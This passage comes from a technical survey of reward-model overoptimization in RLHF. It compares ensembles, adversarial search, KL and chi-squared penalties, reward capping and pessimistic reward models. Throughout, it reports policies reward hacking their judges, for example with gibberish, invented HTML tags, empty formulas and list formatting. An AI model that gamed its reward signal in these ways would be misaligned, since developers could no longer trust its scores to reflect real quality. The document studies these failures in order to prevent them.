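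A weakly varied feature is more difficult. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons and an eigenvalue of 0.0001, the estimated weight had a standard error of 2. That error comes from the data, so members that train fully on the same comparisons will all make it. Giving each member a random resample of the data spreads their weights by about 2, which correctly signals the uncertainty. But the average of the resampled estimates stays close to the estimate from the full dataset, so the alarm works and the averaging doesn't. (This doesn't contradict the identification limit, because resampling relies on the assumption that the error came from having too few comparisons.)

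If labelers ignored a feature, such as whether an answer gives the right dose, resampling the data or retraining the models won't make the ensemble members disagree about it. Taking the lowest score across the ensemble doesn't help either, because every member gives the same score to an answer with the right dose and one with the wrong dose.

Along undetermined directions, taking the lowest score protects much better than averaging. In the earlier example, two reward models learned weights of +4 and −4 for advice to take a double dose. The average neither rewards nor penalizes the advice, while the minimum penalizes it by 4 points. But the minimum also penalizes good features that are unfamiliar. In the earlier paracetamol example, the useful remark about drinking scored 2.9 in one training run and 1.2 in another, while the plain answer scored 2.0 in both. The average slightly favors the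 remark, at 2.05, but its minimum is only 1.2, so optimizing the minimum would train the policy to leave it out.

In a small ensemble, the members' weights on some undetermined directions will also have the same sign by chance. With five members and random weights, this happens for one direction in 16, or about 62 in 1,000. A policy that moved along those directions could raise even the lowest score in the ensemble.

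### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble's disagreement predicts its errors. Because human labels are too inconsistent to measure the error on each comparison, they trained an "oracle" model on the full set of human judgments of summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as ground truth. They trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model (up to 1.3 billion parameters), but each had its own randomly initialized final layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons.

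Gleave and Irving measured an ensemble's uncertainty as the variance of its members' predictions, and its error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. In a separate test on human labels, they used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

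They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. But disagreement can fail to predict error even in a diverse ensemble. If the members' errors were normally distributed with the same variances on every response, their disagreement on a response would be statistically independent of the error in their average. Disagreement is informative only to the extent that the average is less accurate on responses where members disagree more. The test may also have made the ensemble look better than it was, because the oracle learned from the same human labels, so any error the labelers made consistently counted as correct.

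Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, each also labeled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. No number of similar models could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

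Some of these shared errors may be label noise. If people split almost evenly on an item, the majority label is partly arbitrary, so every judge can count as wrong at once. However, Kohli found a similar value of 2.0 independent judges on pairs from RewardBench, a test of preferences between responses.

### Searching for responses on which models disagree

Ordinary responses may cause too little disagreement to be informative. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore train a policy to find responses that cause a lot. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a target reward model $r_1$ and a second model $r_2$. The search policy's reward is

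$$r_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases} r_1-\lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1>T(x),\\ r_1-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt, and $C$ is large enough to make the second case always worse. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the policy mostly looks for responses that the second model scores very low, as long as the target scores them above average.

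To measure success, human annotators compared the discovered responses with alternatives that the target model scored lower. They preferred the alternative in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. For responses from a policy trained on the target's score alone for far longer than usual, they preferred the alternative in only 18% to 24% of cases.

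The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to answers with missing punctuation. Gibberish seems to be a blind direction of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the search could find it because the second model's score did respond to gibberish. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, partly because the search looks for responses that the second model scores low.

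In an experiment that measured true quality with a gold reward model, disagreement correlated with quality at only −0.05 among ordinary responses, but at −0.70 among responses from the search. The target model scored both groups about equally, so the second correlation mostly shows that the other model gave the bad responses low scores. The results still suggest that extreme disagreement is a useful warning, while small differences are mostly noise.

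Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of the discovered responses with ordinary responses that the target model had scored lower, but above the ordinary average. They labeled the ordinary response in each pair as preferred and retrained the reward model with these pairs added. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The procedure took three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the discovered responses were too similar to one another.

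No person checks the new labels, so the method can teach the target model the second model's mistakes. If the second model undervalued the remark about drinking, the search could find answers containing it, and the retraining would then penalize them. A failed search doesn't mean the reward model has no flaws left. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss bad responses when all the reward models score them highly.

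### Ensembles as training rewards

Results from 2023 made ensembles look close to a solution to overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five much smaller proxies. The proxies trained on the same data and differed only in the reward head's starting weights and the order of the data. In some runs, a random 25% of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

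"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble's reward models: the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization). In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than those of single models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

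PPO was harder to control. Optimizing the minimum or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean moved the policy toward responses on which the members disagreed, and the variance between members rose to about 2.5 times its initial value during training. The variance penalty limited the increase to about 20%.

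Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

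All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they often chose different responses. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models chose the same one 43% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 26% if they didn't. The chosen summary's apparent gain over a random one also shrank when other models scored it. Based on the published averages, it fell to 89% of its original size under models with the same pretraining and 76% under models with different pretraining. Models that share pretraining therefore share some errors that can be detected by using a model with a different pretraining seed.

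Summaries chosen by an average single reward model beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time when a larger reward model compared them. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds. The next table gives the larger model's scores for policies trained with reinforcement learning. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

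| Parameters in each reward model | KL penalty weight | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

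With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty made the policy worse in every case, though diverse pretraining made the decline smaller. The type of ensemble made little difference with the largest models, but both types beat a single model.

Some failures persisted with every ensemble. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses. After a policy was trained against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, about 50% of its responses were lists. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. All the members gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so the average score was higher too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves toward outputs far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

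Those are shared oversensitivities, but one of their experiments contains a shared blind direction. They trained policies to summarize news articles, using reward models that scored only whether a summary was consistent with its article. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less is less likely to contradict the article, and the reward didn't measure how informative it was. Diverse pretraining helped little here, as one would expect when every member learned the same flawed task.

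The source of the labels is the more likely reason that Coste and colleagues had better results. Differences in pretraining can't explain those results, since all their ensemble members shared a pretrained model. Their gold model both labeled the data and scored the outcome, so a feature that didn't affect its scores could never count as an error. Their label noise was also random, so it didn't favor any particular feature. Human labelers can have consistent habits, such as a slight preference for copied text, and every member learns them.

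Coste and colleagues mostly stopped PPO after 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues ran it for 20,000 on the assistant and online-post tasks. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data revealed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model, which had. The scores in the table may therefore be too favorable, because the evaluator shares some of the ensemble's errors.

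The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that ensembles beat single models and that reinforcement learning could still exploit the ensembles. They differ more on how to combine scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was best or nearly best, and that the minimum was generally worse. They also pointed out that the minimum is meaningless if members set different baselines for a prompt. If one member scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, the minimum is always that member's score. To prevent this, they added a small training penalty that pushes the scores of the two responses in each pair to sum to zero.

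In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested an ensemble of judges from four model families. Each judge read a solution to a grade-school math problem and gave the probability that the answer was correct. The reward was the average of the judges' log-probabilities. Training was smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to produce empty formulas that most judges accepted, even though its solutions were wrong.

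Giving the judge outside information worked better. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single judge, the policy itself, and included the correct answer in its instructions on some problems. Doing this on 10% of problems kept accuracy stable, and 1% was enough to prevent most of the decline. This is encouraging for features that experts can check on a small sample, but a math answer is much easier to verify than medical advice.

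### Cheaper ensembles and what they may lose

Running five full reward models during training takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses one network with three linear reward heads and takes the lowest of the three scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter network and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this method reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models and needed one pass over the reward-model training data instead of three.

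That is a single small test, and a gold model can't expose errors it shares with the proxies. Heads on the same network have more in common than separate reward models do, since none can recover a feature the network doesn't represent. Three heads can also differ along at most two independent directions in the hidden state, which has thousands of dimensions. They will all assign the same change in reward to any movement perpendicular to those two directions, whether or not the data determined its reward.

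Ensemble members can differ more when each has its own small adjustments to the network's inner layers. Developers often make these adjustments with LoRA, which adds a pair of small trainable matrices to each chosen layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. The adapters still start from the same pretrained network, so they may share errors that separate pretraining would have exposed.

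Training can also preserve differences between heads. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several kinds of uncertainty estimate, describes a penalty that pulls each head toward its own random starting weights. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this lets the heads keep disagreeing about features that the data never varied, and the ensemble needs that disagreement to flag them. But in the paper's tests on fixed data, the underlying model's size and the choice of starting model mattered most. The paper recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modeling, which may improve the estimates on familiar responses but would also give every head that model's blind directions.

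*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards, from which one can derive the training reward. Such a distribution could represent an undetermined direction well, since it would be wide there. But if labelers consistently ignored the dose, a distribution learned from their choices would be the same for 4 grams and 14 grams.

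## Whether regularization protects blind directions

Regularization may limit the harm from a reward model's blind directions even when a developer can't find them. It discourages some solutions by adding a term to a training objective or altering the reward. Some regularizers restrain the policy, and others change the reward model or its scores. A regularizer can make the reward respond to a missing feature only if it adds information about that feature. Most don't, so at best they limit how far the feature drifts.

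### What the KL penalty protects

The KL penalty keeps the reference policy's proportions among answers with equal scores, even though it doesn't measure dose accuracy. A stronger penalty also reduces the drift that comes from accuracy's association with rewarded features, but only by limiting the gain in those features. In the earlier example, where polished answers were less accurate than plain ones, the share of right doses fell from 75% to 61% at $1/\beta=3$, while the share of polished answers rose from 50% to 95%. With a stronger penalty, at $1/\beta=1$, the share of right doses would fall only to 68%, but the share of polished answers would rise only to 73%.

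Staying close to the reference policy also hurts when training would have improved on it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies how policies exploit automatic answer checkers. In one of its experiments, training without a penalty cut the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points. A KL penalty with $\beta=0.3$ undid that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

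In other runs the KL penalty makes little difference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge with KL weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the policies hacked the reward to a similar degree.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even a strong KL penalty can fail. The learned score is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, so that $e^{ax}P(X>x)\to\infty$ for every $a>0$.

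Suppose such errors make the score heavy-tailed too. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of answers scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, without changing the relative odds among them or among the rest. Each of these answers scores more than $t$, so the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more. The divergence from the reference policy is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}.$$

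With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for $t\ge1$, entirely because of error. The table gives three ways to raise the average score by about 10 points.

| Threshold | Share of answers above it, reference policy | Share of answers above it, new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
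|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 6.7% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.67% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.067% | 0.013 |

If the score were normally distributed with the same variance, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 67 nats. In the last row, more than 99.9% of answers come from the same distribution as before, so true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, average true quality approaches the reference policy's as the divergence goes to zero, however high the score rises. In the formula for the exact optimum, $Z(x)$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

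Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues point out that others also achieve very high penalized reward, including some with a large divergence and possibly high true quality. They think failure is more likely when a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can raise its score using little divergence by making rare hacks more extreme.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token strings found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points and add 13 nats of KL divergence. Both models therefore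 looked light-tailed, but a search can't cover every possible response, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Light tails are not enough to make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if quality and error are both light-tailed, quality has no upper bound, and the two are independent. They give an example of how things go wrong without independence. True quality is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 for answers within one point of average quality and is zero for all others, so it averages zero at every level of quality. Among answers that score above a very high threshold, almost all are then middling ones with a large error. (The paper gives their average quality as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, since the best of the middling answers need the smallest error,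 but either way quality stops growing.)

A blind direction violates the independence of error and quality, because a reward model that ignores the dose makes larger errors on worse answers. That error is bounded if the value of a correct dose is bounded, so blindness alone shouldn't produce heavy tails. The catastrophic result mainly concerns oversensitivity and undetermined directions, where the score can rise without limit. Ordinary overoptimization can occur without heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues observed it because error depended on quality.

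### Penalizing chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's responses, minus 1, whereas KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. Chi-squared divergence therefore puts a much larger penalty on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. For the three policies in the table, it is about 4,400, 44,000 and 440,000, rising with the threshold while the KL divergence falls.

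Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this to guarantee a minimum true reward. Let $u$ be the learned reward and $v$ the true reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $\rho>0$ be their correlation there. Then

$$u=\rho\,v+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e,$$

where $e$ also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $v$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of a variable with variance 1 by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. At worst, the policy raises $e$ by that much, which leaves

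$$\Delta v\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\Delta u-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and a policy raises the learned reward by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33 standard deviations. At a divergence of 3, this lower bound is slightly negative, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

The theorem applies only if the policy does nothing that the reference policy never does and the correlation is positive. In the earlier example, where the reward is polish alone and true value is $0.3p+a$, the covariance is −0.1, so the theorem doesn't apply. The developer also needs an estimate of $\rho$ to set the penalty.

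Even when the theorem applies, its guarantee covers only average true reward, which can improve while a feature that matters on few prompts, such as dose accuracy, gets worse. Like the KL optimum, the chi-squared optimum treats equally scored responses alike, so it does not favor the ones with the right dose.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, this is the same as penalizing the distribution of responses, but the choice matters for agents that act repeatedly. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time it moves blood sugar far outside the healthy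 range.

The next table compares true rewards in their five environments, where higher is better. Each penalty uses the weight that gave the best true reward.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
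| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The insulin result is encouraging evidence that regularization can protect blind directions, since the penalty protected patients' health without measuring it. For the language model, though, the two penalties worked almost equally well, and most of the benefit came from having any penalty at all. A developer without access to the true reward would also have trouble choosing the best penalty weight.

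Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that limiting such a divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, which limiting KL divergence can't do. In their experiments, learned and gold rewards also agreed better with their method than with a KL penalty.

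### Steering toward flat regions

Instead of keeping the policy near its starting point, a developer can steer it toward places where the reward model is likely to be accurate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximize

$$J-\gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the policy's average learned reward and $\nabla J$ its gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The penalty favors flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the score.

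The argument is that similar responses tend to get similar scores in a flat region. If true quality also changes little between similar responses, a sharp jump in the score must be an error, so staying in flat regions avoids such errors. The proof covers continuous actions, not text, but in a summarization run with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gradient's size and the reward model's loss on the policy's own outputs fell together.

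The table gives win rates on general instructions and accuracy on grade-school math problems scored by a language-model judge, both in percent.

| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Math, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
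| Math, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The math gains are large. Without a penalty, the policy learned to inflate the judge's scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's oversensitivity to such changes should produce sharp jumps in its scores.

Blind directions are the opposite case. "Up to 4 grams" and "Up to 14 grams" are similar responses that differ enormously in quality, so the assumption about true quality fails along the blind direction. The score is flat there, so the penalty has nothing to correct. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favor flat but wrong maxima and could even cause reward hacking there. They didn't observe this, but GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the preferences and judged the results on general instructions, so those results couldn't expose a blind direction of GPT-4.1 nano itself.

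### Capping the reward

If the trouble comes from extreme scores, a developer can simply bound them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score $r$ with

$$\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference policy's answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference answer. It lies between 0 and 1, so it can't have a heavy tail.

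Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge it against the model before reinforcement learning. After one epoch, the policy won 70.8% of comparisons when trained with the bounded reward and 0.1% when trained with the ordinary one. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0%, perhaps because those limits rise along with the scores. They found that the bounded reward had only a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

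The sigmoid gives equal rewards to equal scores, so it leaves every blind direction unchanged. It can also nearly create new ones. Suppose stating the right dose adds 2 points to an answer's score. This raises the bounded reward from 0.50 to 0.88 if the answer would otherwise score the same as the reference answer, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if it is already 4 points ahead. Late in PPO training, when most answers are far ahead of the reference, the policy would gain almost nothing from getting the dose right.

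The same compression at the bottom of the scale makes it hard to tell a bad answer from a much worse one. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards to prevent catastrophic failure, but they warn that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model itself. Among the reward models that fit the preference data well, they look for one that is least impressed by the policy it leads to:

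$$\min_r\;\max_\pi\;\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]\big)+b\,L(r).$$

Here $L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data and $b$ is its weight. In practice, the method repeatedly selects the highest-scoring of 64 responses under the current reward model, then trains the reward model to lower the scores of the selected responses relative to those of the reference policy's responses, while still fitting the preference data.

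They then trained 1-billion-parameter policies to write summaries. Each cell shows the share of comparisons in which the policy's summary beat a human-written one, followed by the policy's KL divergence.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary, and in this experiment it did. The experiment is also good evidence that a policy can move very far from the reference policy without getting worse. But the resulting policy was only about as good as one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On a movie-review task, the pessimistic reward did better, with 98.3% positive sentiment compared with 91.8%.

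Pessimism can stop a feature from drifting when the data don't determine its weight. Suppose the reward is linear and gives accuracy a weight $c$ that doesn't affect $L$. The derivative of the objective with respect to $c$ is the difference in average accuracy between the selected responses and the reference policy's responses. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so selection leaves average accuracy unchanged. In the example where polish and accuracy have a correlation of −0.4, the pessimistic weight on accuracy is 0.4, just enough to cancel the drift. Like the Mahalanobis penalty, pessimism discourages movement in unfamiliar directions. It preserves the reference policy's average accuracy but doesn't improve it.

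The protection disappears if the labelers saw varied doses and ignored them. Any nonzero weight on the dose then worsens the fit to their choices, so a large $b$ holds the weight near zero and accuracy drifts as before. The theoretical guarantee from Xu and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the true reward generated the preference labels.

### Training a reward model to ignore surface changes

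Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing, typos and extra quotation marks. Leading reward models often changed their choices. As a remedy, they trained a reward model on responses paired with paraphrases $\tilde y$ and added the penalty

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,\qquad \alpha=10.$$

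The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| Part of RewardBench | Original pairs, standard and with penalty | Altered pairs, standard and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 90.5% | 78.3%, 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6%, 66.4% | 54.1%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 78.9% | 75.3%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 84.9% | 65.9%, 69.1% |

Training for invariance can reduce sensitivity to changes that matter, as it did in image classifiers. This might explain why accuracy fell on the original pairs, but some of those pairs also contain giveaways, such as a box around the final answer in every correct math solution, and a model that stops relying on them will score lower. Giveaways explain the safety results less well, because accuracy fell on the altered safety pairs too. Wu and colleagues point out that their training data contain no explicit safety examples. Adding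 the paraphrases as extra training data without the penalty lowered accuracy on the original safety pairs almost as much, to 79.8%, so the penalty itself probably isn't the main cause.

Best-of-64 selection with the penalized model produced better answers than selection with the standard one, winning up to 59% of comparisons. Any new blindness therefore did not outweigh the benefits on average. But Wu and colleagues treat sensitivity to changes in meaning as a separate question. Answering it would require scoring pairs of answers that differ only in one damaged property, before and after consistency training.

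The penalty's effect depends heavily on the paraphrases, which a language model wrote without a strict guarantee that they preserve meaning. If they sometimes weaken a caveat, the penalty also reduces the reward model's weight on caveats. For a linear reward with independent features, it multiplies a feature's weight by $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha q)$, where $\lambda$ is the feature's variance across training responses and $q$ is its average squared change under paraphrasing. If $q$ is a tenth of $\lambda$ for caveats, the penalty halves their weight at $\alpha=10$.

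*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reweights preference pairs instead of teaching equal scores directly. It uses simple rules to neutralize the formatting, wordiness and tone of the preferred response, then measures how much the score gap changes. If the gap changes a lot, it reduces that pair's weight in the loss, to as little as a tenth. It updates these weights throughout training. Weights computed only once, before training, made the reward model worse than no weighting.

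A 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer. Its accuracy barely changed on the easy part (91.3% to 91.1%) and rose from 80.5% to 88.7% on safety. These results show better than those in *reWordBench* that a model can become less responsive to style without a general loss of sensitivity. They don't establish that the model became more sensitive to factual errors, because a smaller weight on style would be enough to produce the gain on hard pairs.

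The method can still lose information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes alter useful content. If an edit for wordiness removes a needed caveat, a reward model that correctly gives credit for the caveat appears to rely on a shortcut, and the method gives that pair less weight. If caveats have an eigenvalue of 0.01 in the training pairs and weight decay has strength 0.001, the learned weight on caveats is about 71% of its true size. If every pair that varies the caveat counts a tenth as much, the learned weight drops to 20%.

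### Adding comparisons that vary the missing feature

Neither consistency training nor reweighting supplies new judgments about doses, but new comparisons do, and few are needed if the dose differs enough within each pair. In the earlier example, 10,000 comparisons with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 left a standard error of 2 on the weight for the dose. Adding 400 pairs in which the dose differs by one unit reduces the standard error to 0.1. Reaching that precision with the original kind of data would take about 4 million comparisons.

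Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, automates this by having a language model list the attributes that matter for a question and write pairs that vary them. It keeps mainly the pairs that an earlier reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence, because these are the most informative. Training on these pairs and on Crome's tie-labeled pairs, which teach invariance, raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also consistently improved best-of-n selection.

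Such comparisons can repair both a blind direction and an undetermined one, but only if the labels are right. A pharmacist can label a pair of doses correctly, as can anyone who takes a verified answer and changes the dose to a wrong one. A language model that hasn't learned the safe limit can't, and it may not list the dose as an attribute to vary. The reward model must also be able to represent the difference between the two doses. And since reward models detect inserted errors more easily than natural ones, edited pairs may not train them to detect the mistakes that policies make.

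Retraining on known failures doesn't always work either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on hacking behaviors discovered during policy training, but policies still learned to hack the new model. The retrained model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, almost the same as the original's 78.48%. Having a separate judge penalize those behaviors during training worked better, but the judge could penalize a behavior only after the policy had started to show it. Bukharin and colleagues had more success with retraining, perhaps because they searched for failures before training the policy. Both efforts targeted responses that the reward model scored too highly, so they are only indirect evidence about how well new comparisons make a reward model respond to a feature that doesn't affect its scores.
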